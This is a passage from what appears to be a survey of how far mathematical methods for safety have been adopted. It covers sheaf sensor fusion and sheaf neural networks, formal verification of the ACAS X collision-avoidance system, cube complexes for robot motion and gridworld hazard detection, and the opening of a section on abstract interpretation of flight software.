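The journal that published the bear study also published its reviews. One reviewer recommended rejection, calling the draft "more like a report, or a case study" and its novelty unclear. Joslyn, Charles, DePerno and their co-authors replied that they disagreed and could not address the comments. When another reviewer asked about limitations, they agreed that any fusion method can in principle be written as a sheaf. They also conceded that, although users don't have to estimate uncertainties in advance, they do have to build a detailed model of how the sensors interact, and that including every multi-way interaction adds to the computation.

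If every rival method is a sheaf, then choosing sheaves rules nothing out. People make a similar complaint about category theory. The benefit has to come from tools that sheaf theory provides and engineers would otherwise lack.

The consistency radius is the best candidate, but with four sensors an engineer could get the same numbers by converting the readings to common coordinates and measuring the distances between them. The sheaf would be more helpful in a network of hundreds of mismatched sensors, where keeping track of which readings are comparable is hard. The bear study was too small to test this because the team wanted a model they could interpret completely.

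Cohomology is the more distinctive tool, but there is little evidence that it is useful. Ayzenberg and colleagues, who are enthusiasts, report a "dearth of papers" showing that the higher cohomology of general sheaves has practical value. They also describe promising work in structural engineering, where cohomology is used to count the ways a framework can move, and a theorem by Robinson that uses cohomology to guarantee that a signal can be recovered from samples.

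### Sheaf neural networks

The most active use of sheaves is now in machine learning. A *graph neural network* makes predictions about items joined by links, such as the atoms in a molecule, by repeatedly mixing each item's data with that of its neighbours. Simple mixing makes neighbours' data more alike, which is unhelpful when linked items tend to belong to different classes. Many rounds of mixing can erase the differences between items.

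A sheaf changes what counts as agreement. Give each item $u$ a vector $x_u$, and each end of a link $e$ a matrix $F_{u,e}$ as its restriction map. The *sheaf Laplacian* $L$ adds up the disagreements around each item:

$$(Lx)_u = \sum_{e=\{u,v\}} F_{u,e}^{\top}\left(F_{u,e}\,x_u - F_{v,e}\,x_v\right).$$

Repeatedly subtracting a small multiple of $Lx$ from $x$ moves the data towards a global section. For example, suppose two linked items start at 3 and 1. If both maps are multiplication by 1, this is ordinary mixing and both values end at 2. If one map is instead multiplication by −1, agreement means having opposite values, so the items end at 1 and −1 and stay different however long the process runs. A *sheaf neural network* uses steps like this as its layers, and most current versions learn the maps from data.

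Papers that introduce new sheaf networks tend to report gains. Bourgerie, Girdzijauskas and Fodor (*Deep Neural Sheaf Diffusion*, 2026) tested theirs on nine real datasets and found that it consistently beat standard graph networks where neighbouring nodes tend to differ. Fiorini, Aktas and colleagues (*Sheaves Reloaded*, 2026) report that a version for directed links beat many competitors on twelve benchmarks.

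Sheaf networks have done less well in tests against stronger competitors. In a broader comparison published in August 2026, *Benchmarking Sheaf Neural Networks for Inductive Tasks*, Fiorini, Coppola and Liò added sheaf layers to a training recipe that works well for ordinary graph networks and tested the result on 14 datasets. The sheaf networks did not match the best published result on any of them. They trailed by an average of 1.4% on the four datasets where they came closest and 30% on the four where they did worst. In predicting the functions of small proteins, the best sheaf network scored 0.638 and a well-tuned ordinary network scored 0.726.

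The recipe may favour the networks it was designed for, since its method of normalising data made the sheaf networks fail on one dataset. Even so, the researchers found that the surrounding components explained more of the variation in performance (26.7%) than all the sheaf-specific choices together (21.1%), and they advise focusing on those components.

Other researchers have asked whether the learned maps matter at all. Hernandez Caralt, Gonzalez i Catala and colleagues (2026), in *On the Necessity of Learnable Sheaf Laplacians*, replaced every map with the identity, which leaves data unchanged, and matched several networks with learned maps. Liu (2026), in *Learned, Relied Upon, or Necessary?*, ran a more detailed test on the network of Bourgerie and colleagues. Liu retrained it from scratch with several simpler kinds of map, including these three:

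| Dataset | Learned map for each link | Identity maps | One learned pair per layer | Learned maps, randomly reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman-Empire | **0.845** | 0.774 | 0.779 | 0.777 |
| Amazon-Ratings | **0.478** | 0.431 | 0.446 | 0.476 |
| Questions | 0.772 | 0.730 | 0.729 | **0.775** |
| Tolokers | 0.846 | 0.841 | 0.840 | **0.849** |
| Minesweeper | 0.935 | 0.945 | **0.948** | 0.926 |

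The first two rows give accuracy. The other rows give the chance that the network ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Bold marks the best of the four.

The full sheaf clearly helps on Roman-Empire, where the items are words and the links are grammatical. On the next three datasets, giving each link a map taken at random from another link works about as well, so any benefit from the maps there doesn't come from accurately describing how particular neighbours relate. On Minesweeper, the best version shares one pair of maps across each layer and uses less than 1% of the full model's map parameters.

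Liu also found that when the network was retrained with something simpler in place of the maps, it often did just as well. Shuffling the maps in a finished network lowered its score in all 50 cases, but the rest of the network had adapted to those maps during training, so the drop can make them seem more important than they are.

### Where the case stands

Sheaf-based sensor fusion is at level 3, a proof of concept. The bear study used real field data, but the wildlife scientists who collected it were co-authors, so the study does not count as outside use. The replies to the reviewers also mention tracking vehicles under tree cover and finding hidden radio transmitters, but only as research demonstrations. No use by an outside operator turned up in the bear study, its reviews or the 2025 survey, though the search did not cover patents, product manuals or military records.

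Sheaf neural networks are also at level 3. They have more researchers and better software. In November 2026, Borgi, Severino and colleagues released an open-source library with 15 families of these networks (*Sheaf-MPNN*). Ayzenberg and colleagues list trials in film recommendation and document summarising, but these are tests on research datasets. Wider adoption would not make the networks a safety method, because they produce predictions without a certificate.

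The best explanation for why sheaves haven't been taken up in sensor fusion is that existing methods already tell users what they most want to know. Someone tracking a bear wants to know where it is, and the collar alone located it to within about 16 metres. The consistency radius shows only whether the sensors contradict one another, and it requires careful modelling first. That modelling could be worth the effort where an undetected contradiction is dangerous, such as between an aircraft's instruments. A convincing trial would use a large network run by an independent operator and show that the sheaf caught faults the operator's existing checks had missed.

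## Two ways of proving that aircraft stay apart

A sheaf can describe what a machine might do over time as well as what its sensors report. In the 2010s, mathematicians and aerospace engineers used this idea to reason about keeping aircraft apart. During the same years, another team studied the same problem with a logic designed for systems that combine software and physical motion. The US government paid for both projects, but only the second led to changes in a real product.

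### How onboard collision avoidance works

After a series of mid-air collisions, the FAA decided in the 1970s to develop the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which large passenger aircraft must now carry. The FAA later completely redesigned the system, as ACAS X, to handle drones and busier skies.

*A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) describes how ACAS X works. Its sensors estimate the positions of the aircraft that carries it (the *ownship*) and any *intruder*. If the two might collide, the system issues an *advisory* to the ownship's pilot, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". The system never advises a turn. The designers assume that the pilot responds to a first advisory within 5 seconds and then accelerates up or down at a minimum of a quarter of gravity.

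The aim is to prevent a *near mid-air collision*, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet (152 metres) horizontally and 100 feet (30 metres) vertically. The forbidden zone around the ownship is therefore shaped like a hockey puck.

ACAS X chooses its advice from a large table of scores. A computer filled in the table by optimisation, with a large penalty for a near collision. Each advisory also carried a small penalty, because pilots won't accept a system that constantly interrupts them. No engineer wrote the resulting rules, and nobody can check them by reading. Interpolation between the table's entries creates at least half a trillion cases, according to *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021).

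### Temporal type theory

Separation between aircraft depends on radars, pilots and airframes as well as the onboard unit. Engineers describe these parts with different mathematics: differential equations for motion, state diagrams for software, and delays for people. Spivak and Schultz (2019), in *A topos-theoretic approach to systems and behavior*, say that combining these descriptions currently happens "in engineers' heads". Relying on this seemed risky because NextGen, the US air traffic programme, aimed to double the number of aircraft in the sky.

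Schultz and Spivak therefore built one language for all the components in *Temporal Type Theory* (2017). They assign each component a sheaf that lists its possible behaviours over every length of time. The sheaf's restriction maps cut a long behaviour down to a shorter one.

These sheaves form a *topos*, roughly a system of objects that behave like sets, with its own logic. In that logic, a statement's truth value is the collection of time intervals over which it holds, rather than simply true or false as in ordinary logic.

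*Temporal Landscapes* (Fong, Speranzon and Spivak, 2021) uses an example to show why intervals matter. One guard leaves a room at time 3, and another arrives at time 2 and stays until time 4. Somebody is present at every moment between 1.5 and 3.5, but neither guard is there throughout. If a warning light signals danger by blinking twice, at 1.5 and 3.5, neither guard sees both blinks. The logic distinguishes between somebody always being present and the same person always being present, so a designer can see that the guards need to talk to each other.

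The case study starts with a *contract* for each component, which states what the component must do. It uses the aircraft's altitude $a$ and four positive constants: a safe altitude, an extra margin, the pilot's delay and the rate of climb.

- **Altitude.** It is never negative.
- **Collision-avoidance unit.** It commands a climb whenever $a < \text{safe} + \text{margin}$ and level flight whenever $a$ is above that threshold.
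- **Pilot.** The pilot passes on every command after exactly the delay.
- **Aircraft.** It climbs at exactly the given rate when told to climb, and otherwise stays level.

Schultz and Spivak prove that these contracts together guarantee

$$a \ge \text{safe} \quad\text{at all times}\quad t > \text{delay} + \frac{\text{safe}}{\text{rate}}.$$

The aircraft never descends, so it only has to reach the safe altitude once. If it is above the safe altitude at time safe/rate, the proof is finished. If not, it has been below the threshold from the start, so the unit has commanded a climb the whole time. The pilot passes on that command one delay later, and the aircraft then climbs for safe/rate seconds, which gains exactly the safe altitude.

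An engineer could do this with a quick hand calculation. Schultz and Spivak's achievement is to combine a discrete command, a human delay and a differential equation in one formal proof. But the original problem was to keep pairs of aircraft apart, and in their version, which they call a "toy example", one aircraft avoids the ground. They also assume that the unit measures altitude perfectly, the pilot never makes a mistake and the aircraft changes its vertical speed instantly.

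The logic is also so general that no algorithm can settle every question in it. Schultz and Spivak call it "wildly undecidable". They suggest using existing automatic tools for the parts those tools can handle and importing the results. Proof assistants could check the final argument, but a person would still have to find it.

NASA and the US Air Force's research office funded the work. *Case Study*, published by Topos Institute, which Spivak later joined, credits researchers at the aerospace company Honeywell with recruiting him and mentions a "multimillion dollar grant". It also quotes NASA's official assessment, in which the agency praised the project as very innovative but doubted that it would have succeeded with anyone other than Spivak. That doubt is also a warning about adoption, since outsiders would have to manage without him.

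The later work stayed close to the original team. *Abstraction, Composition and Contracts* (Speranzon, Spivak and Varadarajan, 2018), which Spivak wrote with two Honeywell researchers, uses a "simple but instructive example". In 2021 Fong, Speranzon and Spivak acknowledged that temporal type theory can be "rather difficult to interpret" and offered pictures of the truth values as a remedy, again with small examples such as agents moving on a grid.

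NASA has kept an interest in the wider field. Mahlum, Jarvis and colleagues (2025), from NASA and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, apply category theory to the design of aviation systems and call their memorandum a "starting point" for putting the ideas into practice. This interest in category theory does not show that anyone uses this particular logic, and a search of the authors' later talks, the Topos Institute's account and NASA's record of the memorandum found no airline, manufacturer or regulator using it.

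### Differential dynamic logic and safe regions

*Differential dynamic logic*, developed by the computer scientist André Platzer, deals with *hybrid systems*, which mix discrete decisions with continuous motion. Its statements have the form $p \rightarrow [\alpha]\,q$, which means that if $p$ holds at the start, then $q$ holds after every possible run of the program $\alpha$, which can contain differential equations. The prover KeYmaera and its successor, KeYmaera X, check the proofs.

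Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, give an overview of how they applied this logic to the FAA's system, and their 2016 paper extends the work. Proving the whole table safe was out of the question, partly because it would be false. If two aircraft are already too close, no advice can save them. The team instead worked out a *safe region* for each advisory, the set of situations in which following it always prevents a near collision. In outline, the theorem is

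$$\text{start} \wedge L \;\rightarrow\; \big[(\text{advise};\ \text{steer};\ \text{fly})^*\big]\ \text{no near collision}.$$

Here $L$ is the condition that the intruder is in the safe region of the current advisory. In the "advise" step, the system keeps that advisory or picks a new one whose safe region contains the intruder. In the "steer" step, the pilot chooses any acceleration that complies with the advisory. In the "fly" step, both aircraft move according to differential equations. The star means that the cycle can repeat any number of times.

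To find the region for a climb advisory, Jeannin and colleagues imagine the laziest pilot who still complies. This pilot accelerates upwards as gently as the rules allow until reaching the advised rate, then holds it. Every other compliant path lies on or above this one. An intruder is therefore safe if it stays below, or to the side of, the puck as the puck travels along the lazy path. Let $r$ be the horizontal distance to the intruder, $r_v$ the closing speed, $h$ the intruder's height relative to the ownship and $h_n(t)$ the height the lazy pilot has gained by time $t$. The puck has radius $r_p$ and half-height $h_p$. The condition is that, for every $t \ge 0$,

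$$|r - r_v t| > r_p \quad\text{or}\quad h - h_n(t) < -h_p.$$

This formula is convenient for proofs but slow to evaluate, because it refers to every future moment. The team derived an equivalent formula by hand that describes the edge of the region as a series of parabolas and straight lines. A computer can evaluate this version from the present positions and speeds alone. KeYmaera X verified that the two formulas agree. It also verified that a three-dimensional encounter reduces to a head-on one in two dimensions, provided neither aircraft turns.

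The proof took hundreds of hours of human work, according to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), which presents a way to generate the explicit formula by computer.

### A head-on encounter

Suppose two aircraft are flying towards each other at the same altitude, 10 km apart, with a closing speed of 400 m/s. The intruder stays level. ACAS X tells the ownship's pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 7.6 m/s, and the pilot takes 5 seconds to respond. The aircraft will pass after $10{,}000/400 = 25$ seconds, so the climb lasts 20 seconds and gives a separation of

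$$7.6 \times (25-5) = 152 \text{ metres}.$$

The required margin is 30.5 metres, so this looks like a comfortable miss. Strictly, the margin must already be there when the horizontal gap shrinks to 500 feet, at 24.6 seconds. The separation at that moment depends heavily on what the pilot does:

| Pilot's behaviour | Height above the intruder at 24.6 s |
|---|---|
| Stays level for 5 s, then climbs at 7.6 m/s at once | 149 m |
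| Stays level for 5 s, then accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity until climbing at 7.6 m/s | 137 m |
| Accelerates downwards at a third of gravity for 5 s, then responds as in the row above | −9 m |

In the last row, the ownship is still recovering from its dive when it passes 9 metres below the intruder. Jeannin and colleagues allow for such a dive in some of their calculations, because a pilot might be starting a descent when the advisory arrives. Under that assumption, the climb advisory is outside its safe region at 10 km and would need about 12 km. By symmetry, a descent advisory fails too. The team calls this situation *unresolvable*, meaning that no available advisory passes the test.

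The theorem from temporal type theory also applies to the first row if $a$ stands for height above the intruder. It guarantees the margin after $5 + 30.5/7.6 \approx 9$ seconds, when the aircraft are still 6.4 km apart. But its contracts exclude the dive in the last row, since they require that $a$ is never negative and that the aircraft never descends. The logic could express more realistic contracts, but then somebody would have to prove a harder theorem.

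### Checking the real table

Jeannin and colleagues used an explicit formula for each safe region to check the advice in a development version of ACAS X. They tested all 648,591,384,375 combinations of positions, speeds and earlier advisories stored in the table. One set of checks in the later study took about eight days on ten computers with 48 cores each.

Jeannin and colleagues counted a point as a *counterexample* if the table's advice failed the test and some other advisory would have passed. With a 3-second pilot delay, they found 15.16 billion counterexamples, or 2.3% of the table. The other 97.7% includes the unresolvable points, so not all of it was safe. The percentage also depends on which points are included. In the 2016 paper, a similar test covered only the roughly 196 billion points at which no advisory was already in force, and it produced 14.95 billion counterexamples, or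 7.6% of those points.

In some counterexamples, the table's advice was bad. In one, the ownship was climbing at 3,000 feet per minute and the intruder, 1,200 feet higher and 4,000 feet away, was descending at the same rate. Without an advisory, the ownship would have passed about 1,000 feet above the intruder. The table's advisory was "do not climb", and levelling off brought the two within 67 feet of each other vertically. The main cause was an inaccurate estimate of horizontal timing in the table, and the developers began improving that part of the system.

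Simulation could also find such faults. Jeannin and colleagues report that the developers' simulations independently found a very similar case.

Many other counterexamples were false alarms. The test assumed that the pilot would follow the first advisory forever, but ACAS X often starts with mild advice and strengthens it later. The designers complained that the test was too strict, so the team defined a *safeable* advisory as one that is already safe or that a later advisory can still make safe. The number of counterexamples then fell to between 32 million and 899 million, or at most 0.14% of the table, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations.

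These cases are more worrying because changing the advice later may not keep the aircraft apart. In one, both aircraft were descending and the table's advice for the ownship was to keep descending. Even the steepest descent available in later advice would not have avoided the intruder, but an immediate climb would have. The team turned cases like this into short test encounters and shared them with the developers.

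The checks fall well short of proving ACAS X safe. They assume perfect sensors and an intruder that flies in a straight line, and they ignore adjustments the system makes to the scores in flight. They also cover only the stored points, although the system interpolates between them and can select an advisory that is not the best choice at any neighbouring point. The 2021 paper on collision avoidance games removes the straight-line assumption by letting the intruder manoeuvre independently, for example because its pilot is confused.

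### Why the outcomes differed

The two projects differed most in their access to a real system. The FAA office responsible for TCAS sponsored the ACAS X study, and the study's team worked closely with the developers while the design could still change. The team could therefore use a theorem about safe regions to list specific faults. Schultz and Spivak had a description of the airspace but no comparable product to test, so they could only use their theorem to confirm that their own simplified contracts fitted together.

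Failure was also more informative in the ACAS X study. When the table's advice failed the test, the test gave specific positions and speeds that an engineer could simulate. Even the false alarms helped, because the designers could explain what was wrong with the test. If someone fails to prove a theorem in temporal type theory, the contracts may be inadequate, or the person may not have found the proof.

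Automation is only part of the explanation. The safety of hybrid systems is also undecidable in general, and people did much of the proving in KeYmaera X. But the logic let them reduce the hard steps to polynomial inequalities, which algorithms can in principle settle. Once the proof was complete, checking each table entry took only arithmetic.

One pair of projects is too little evidence to conclude that more abstract mathematics is less useful. Platzer's logic had an advantage because he designed it for hybrid systems, whereas toposes came from pure mathematics. The projects also had different goals. Jeannin and colleagues analysed one component, while Schultz and Spivak wanted to combine many components from different suppliers, a problem that the ACAS X proofs don't address. A fairer comparison would apply both methods to the same real system, with the same budget and with engineers willing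 to act on the results.

Temporal type theory is at level 2 of the adoption scale because its airspace theorem concerns a toy example. Differential dynamic logic narrowly reaches level 4. A joint project would normally stay at level 3, but the ACAS X developers supplied data and also used the results to improve their product. The evidence for this comes from the verification team's papers, not from the developers. Level 5 would require a document showing that a regulator relied on the proofs when approving ACAS X, and neither paper reports one.

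## Non-positively curved cube complexes in robotics and gridworld safety

Many machines move in steps rather than continuously. A warehouse robot may go from one marked square to the next, and a robot arm may turn its joints through fixed angles. Engineers can map everything such a machine can do by drawing a point for each configuration and a line, or *edge*, for each move. Planning a motion means finding a route through the map. In the early 2000s, Ghrist and other mathematicians began filling in such maps with squares and cubes, which made them easier to navigate. Two researchers later used defects in the filling to look for danger among AI agents.

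### State complexes and their curvature

*State Complexes for Metamorphic Robots* (Abrams and Ghrist, 2004) starts from the map of points and edges. Two moves are independent if neither disturbs anything the other needs, so the machine can make them in either order or at the same time. The four configurations involved are the corners of a square, which the paper fills in. It also fills in a cube for every three independent moves, and a $k$-dimensional cube for every $k$. The result is the *state complex*. Crossing a cube along its diagonal means making all its moves at once.

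In a sliding-block puzzle, moving a row and then a column may lead to the same arrangement as moving the column first, but moving both together would jam them, so the square for those two moves stays empty. The cubes therefore show which moves can safely overlap, information missing from the points and edges alone.

Each cube is flat inside, but the space can bend where cubes meet. Four squares around a point lie flat, like floor tiles. Three make the corner of a box, which has positive curvature, and five or more make a saddle, which has negative curvature. For spaces of any dimension, mathematicians compare triangles. Take a triangle whose sides are shortest paths in the space, and draw a flat triangle with the same side lengths. Pick two points on the sides of the first triangle, at distance $d$, and let $d'$ be the distance between the matching points on the flat one. The space is *CAT(0)*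 if

$$d \le d'$$

for every such pair in every triangle. It is *non-positively curved* if this holds for all sufficiently small triangles.

The difference between non-positively curved and CAT(0) spaces matters for planning. Ghrist and Peterson note in *The Geometry and Topology of Reconfiguration* (2007) that a space is CAT(0) exactly when it is non-positively curved and every loop in it can shrink to a point. Abrams and Ghrist describe two square tiles that slide around a rectangular obstacle. The tiles' state complex is non-positively curved, but it is not CAT(0) because it has the overall shape of a ring, so the tiles can reach the far side by going either way round.

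In a CAT(0) space, there is only one shortest path between any two points. Suppose there were two from $p$ to $q$, both of length $L$. Take any point $r$ on one path, at distance $a$ from $p$, and the point $s$ at the same distance along the other. The triangle with corners $p$, $r$ and $q$ has sides $a$, $L-a$ and $L$, so its flat copy collapses to a line segment on which $r$ and $s$ land in the same place. Distances in the space are no greater than in the flat copy, so $r$ and $s$ are the same point and the two paths coincide.

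In 1987 the geometer Mikhail Gromov found a way to test whether a cube complex is non-positively curved without measuring triangles. A cube complex is non-positively curved exactly when it satisfies *Gromov's link condition* at every configuration: if every pair of moves in a set is independent, then all the moves are independent together, and the complex contains the one cube they span. The corner of an empty box fails this condition because three squares meet there without a solid cube filling the space between them.

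Abrams and Ghrist proved that the state complex is always non-positively curved if the rules are local, meaning that whether a move is legal depends only on what is nearby. The proof is short because they define a set of moves as independent when every pair in it is. They also show how a realistic requirement can make the result fail. A robot made of many units, for example, may have to stay in one piece so that power reaches all of them. Three moves might each open a gap in a different place, and the robot might stay connected with any two of the gaps but fall apart with all three. The complex is then missing a cube, which marks a real hazard that checking the moves in pairs would not find.

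### Shape-changing robots and an arm in a tunnel

Abrams and Ghrist considered robots made of identical units that pivot or slide around one another to change the robot's shape. The number of shapes grows exponentially with the number of units, so building the whole state complex is usually impossible. Their algorithm instead takes any legal sequence of moves, perhaps from a fast but wasteful planner, and shortens it. It brings a move forward whenever the move is independent of everything in the preceding batch, and deletes moves that undo each other.

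In one example, three hexagonal units travel along a base of $N$ other units. Moving one unit at a time takes $3N+13$ steps, and the algorithm reduces this to $N+2$. For a base of 100 units, that is 102 steps instead of 313.

Methods that improve a route bit by bit often get stuck on one that no small change can shorten, even though a better one exists. Non-positive curvature prevents this among the routes into which the original can be gradually deformed, so the algorithm always reaches the fastest of them. It does not determine whether going round the other side of a hole would be faster still, a problem Abrams and Ghrist leave open.

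Ghrist and Peterson, partly funded by DARPA, extended the theory to any system with local, reversible moves. Their examples include robots on factory tracks and droplets that electric currents push around a chip. They worked through these examples on paper, without experiments.

Federico Ardila and his collaborators looked for robots whose state complexes are CAT(0), where there are no holes to go round. Ardila, Baker and Yatchak (2013), in *Moving robots efficiently using the combinatorics of CAT(0) cubical complexes*, studied an arm made of unit-length links, fixed at one end in a tunnel one unit high. The arm can swap the directions of two consecutive links or rotate its last link. With one link it has 2 positions, with two it has 3, with three it has 5, and so on along the Fibonacci sequence. An arm with 100 links has about $9\times10^{20}$. (The slides of Ardila (2017), in *Using CAT(0)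 cube complexes to move robots efficiently*, give about $3.5\times10^{20}$, which is the count for 98 links.)

The team avoided searching this enormous map by using what Ardila calls a "remote control", a list of elementary moves showing which moves must come before others and which exclude each other. Such a list is enough to rebuild a whole CAT(0) cube complex, and finding one for a robot proves that its complex is CAT(0). For the 100-link arm, the list has only about 2,500 entries.

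The list is short because the arm behaves like particles on a line. Each link has a slot, numbered from the base, and the slot holds a particle when the link is vertical. Swapping two links moves a particle by one slot, and rotating the last link adds or removes a particle at the end. Particles always have an empty slot between them, so they can never pass each other.

A four-link arm that starts out straight needs five moves to finish with links 1 and 4 vertical. One particle enters at slot 4 and moves through slots 3 and 2 to slot 1. Another enters at slot 4 once the first has reached slot 2. The first particle's final move and the second particle's entry are independent, so the arm can make both at once and finish in four steps. At every step, the general minimum-time algorithm likewise makes all the moves that the robot still needs and the list already allows.

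*CAT(0) geometry, robots, and society* (Ardila-Mantilla, 2019) describes an extension to tunnels of any height and a Python program that calculates and animates the best motion. After a student workshop in Colombia, one participant, Arlys Asprilla, built a prototype arm. Ardila-Mantilla doesn't report that the algorithm controlled the arm, and calls the mathematical model "very simplified, and probably far from direct applications".

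This line of work likely stayed there for several reasons. Many robots don't have CAT(0) state complexes. In his 2017 slides, Ardila opens with a robotic snake that can move at both ends, and later admits that for such robots "we do not know what to do!" Robot designers also have an established alternative. *On the complexity of constrained reconfiguration and motion planning* (2025) notes that many leading planners sample reasonable local choices. Such planners don't need a theorem about the shape of the whole map, and a good route is often enough.

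Ardila-Mantilla also had ethical reservations. Three days after the team finished its program in July 2016, police in Dallas used a robot to kill a suspect. Ardila-Mantilla writes that once the research seemed to have real uses, he became anxious and selective about discussing it and looked for applications outside robotics. The method may therefore have lost the person most likely to promote it, although anyone could have used the published algorithms.

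### Gridworlds and the missing cubes

A *gridworld* is a simulated floor of square cells on which agents move one cell at a time and may push or pull objects. AI researchers use gridworlds because they take little computing power and are easy to understand. Some are built for safety research. *Making progress in Trustworthy AI using DeepMind’s AI Safety Gridworlds* (Ghoor and Shock, 2025) surveys solutions to a set of gridworlds that the AI company DeepMind designed as simplified versions of real safety problems.

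Thomas Burns and the mathematician Robert Tang brought state complexes to gridworlds in *Detecting danger in gridworlds using Gromov's Link Condition*, which they posted in 2022. A machine-learning journal published the final version (Burns and Tang, 2023) in December 2023.

The approach is easiest to see on a 2 by 2 grid with two identical agents. There are six configurations: four with the agents side by side and two with them on a diagonal. Each side-by-side configuration is one move away from both diagonal ones, which gives eight edges and six loops of four moves. The state complex fills in two of these loops. In one, each agent moves independently between the top and bottom rows, and in the other, between the left and right columns. Following any of the other four loops makes the agents swap places. Those loops should stay empty to preserve the information that the agents have moved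 around each other, which mathematicians call *braiding*.

The original definition also leaves a hole in the complex when one agent walks around a loop of four otherwise unoccupied cells. The loop encloses no obstacle, so the hole is an artefact. Burns and Tang fill it with an extra square, which they call a *dance*. A dance uses all four cells, so it is independent of another agent's move only if that agent stays out of them.

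The proof that every state complex passes Gromov's test no longer applies once dances are added. Suppose agent A is at $(0,0)$ and agent B is at $(2,1)$, a knight's move away. A can step to $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$, and a dance through $(1,1)$ joins these two moves. B can step to $(1,1)$. Every pair of these three moves spans a square, but the three don't span a cube, because A's dance and B's step both need the cell $(1,1)$.

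If B is instead at $(2,2)$, two diagonal steps from A, each agent has a dance that passes through $(1,1)$. Any three of the four moves in these dances span a cube, but all four together do not.

Burns and Tang prove that when the grid contains agents and no objects, the condition can fail only if some pair of agents is a knight's move or a two-step bishop's move apart. They had hoped to find no defects, but Burns recalled in *Enter the Gridworld*, a press release from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, that they "found heaps of these little annoyances" and began to wonder whether the defects meant something.

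### Do the defects find danger?

OIST reports that the defects match exactly the places where agents might collide. This is wrong if a collision means that two agents step into the same cell at the same moment. On a 3 by 3 grid, two identical agents have 36 configurations, few enough to classify by hand:

| Position of the two agents | Configurations | Could both step into the same cell? | Link condition |
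|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side | 12 | No | Holds |
| Diagonal neighbours | 8 | Yes | Holds |
| Two cells apart in a row or column | 6 | Yes | Holds |
| A knight's move apart | 8 | No | Fails |
| A two-step bishop's move apart | 2 | No | Fails |

The condition holds in all 14 configurations where the next step could cause a collision, and fails in 10 where it could not.

Burns answers that the defects mark "the moment before the collision", which is partly right. When agents are a knight's move apart, a single step by either one can make them diagonal neighbours, which could then collide. But agents three cells apart in a row are also one step from danger, and the link condition holds there. It holds at every distance when two agents approach each other head-on along a corridor, so a collision warning based on it would miss one of the most obvious cases.

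A developer who does want to find the configurations in the theorem can do so without any geometry. It is enough to take each pair of agents and subtract their coordinates, a shortcut that Burns and Tang point out themselves. Five agents make ten pairs. By contrast, the full state complex for five identical agents on a 10 by 10 grid has

$$\binom{100}{5} = 75{,}287{,}520$$

configurations. This number somewhat overstates the problem, since the link condition can be tested at one configuration without building the rest. Even so, listing the available moves and looking for missing cubes takes more work than ten subtractions and gives the same answer.

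Burns and Tang stress that their method requires no training. It examines the environment rather than an agent's behaviour, so a developer could look for defects before any agent exists and use the results when training one. This is an advantage over watching trained agents until something goes wrong, although subtracting coordinates provides the same advantage.

A better argument for the geometry is that it may extend to worlds with more complicated moves. Burns suggests adding doors, buttons and enemies, for which nobody has a simple list of dangerous positions. The link condition could catch hazards that checking pairs of moves would miss, as with the robot that falls apart only when three moves happen together. In the gridworlds covered by the theorem, however, every defect comes from just two agents. To show that the method is useful, someone would have to find an environment where it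 reveals a hazard that simpler checks miss. Adding objects does not guarantee such a hazard, and in the published abstract the match between defects and danger is claimed only for "agent-only cases".

### Where the case stands

Both lines of work are at level 2 of the adoption scale. Burns and Tang call their result a "proof-of-concept" and support it with theorems and small computed examples. The robotics papers contain theorems, worked examples and a simulated arm. The prototype from Colombia would raise the robotics work to level 3 if the team had documented running the algorithm on it.

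The best lead to outside use is a 2010 paper on modular robots by Larkworthy and Ramamoorthy, which Burns and Tang cite as an application of the framework, but that citation alone is not enough for level 4. More recent papers use the mathematics for further theory. For example, *Markov chains, CAT(0) cube complexes, and enumeration* (2024) applies it to how quickly random processes approach their long-run behavior, and *The Reeb Structure of Bend Distance in Grid Domains* (2026) cites the robotics papers in a study of paths on grids.

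Burns also gave a 2022 workshop talk, *Topology and geometry of gridworld dynamics in learned representations*. A search of the authors' later work and of recent papers on robot planning and multi-agent safety found no use of the gridworld result, though it did not follow every citation. Researchers are still working on collision avoidance among learning agents, using other approaches. *Resolving conflicting constraints in multi-agent reinforcement learning with layered safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) adds layers of protection to agents that learn by trial and error, because learning alone doesn't guarantee safety.

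The same geometry fits a problem in biology more naturally. Billera, Holmes and Vogtmann proved in 2001 that the space of possible evolutionary trees is a CAT(0) cube complex. Any two trees therefore have a unique shortest path between them, which lets biologists measure how far apart competing trees are and average them. Biologists want to know the shortest path itself, whereas for a robot it mainly saves time. The robot's safety depends on whether the engineers correctly listed its legal configurations and independent moves, and that list is an input to the curvature theorems.

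## Lattice theory and the analysis of flight software

Software also moves in steps, from one state (the values of all its variables) to the next. An engineer could in principle map those states as Abrams and Ghrist mapped the configurations of a robot, but a flight-control program with 10,000 variables has far too many states to map. Lattice theory lets engineers use an approximate map instead. Airbus has used this approach on its flight-control software.

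The analysis aims to rule out simple errors, such as dividing by zero. In 1996 a number too large for the memory set aside for it, an error called an overflow, led to the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket. The accident renewed interest in preventing such errors, according to a 2019 summary from IEEE CSS, a society of control engineers.

### Lattices, fixed points and Galois connections

A *lattice* is an ordered collection in which any two members have a least upper bound (the smallest member above both) and a greatest lower bound. Sets of numbers form a lattice under inclusion, with the union of two sets as their least upper bound. Intervals form a coarser lattice. For example, the smallest interval containing both [0, 1] and [5, 6] is [0, 6], which also includes the numbers between 1 and 5.

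A *fixed point* of a function $F$ is an $x$ with $F(x)=x$. Alfred Tarski published a theorem in 1955 that guarantees fixed points under two conditions. Suppose every collection of members of an ordered set, even an infinite one, has a least upper bound, and $F$ maps the set to itself and preserves the order. Then $F$ has a least fixed point, which is less than or equal to every $x$ that satisfies $F(x)\le x$.

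To apply this to a program, let $F(S)$ be the program's starting states together with every state it can reach in one step from the set $S$. The least fixed point is the set of all states the program can reach. If none of these states contains an error, the program is safe. No algorithm can compute this set for every program.

Cousot and Cousot (1977), in *Abstract interpretation*, replaced the set of states with a coarse description, such as one interval for each variable. A *Galois connection* ties the two together. One map, $\alpha$, takes a set of states to its best description, and another, $\gamma$, takes a description to all the states that fit it. They must satisfy

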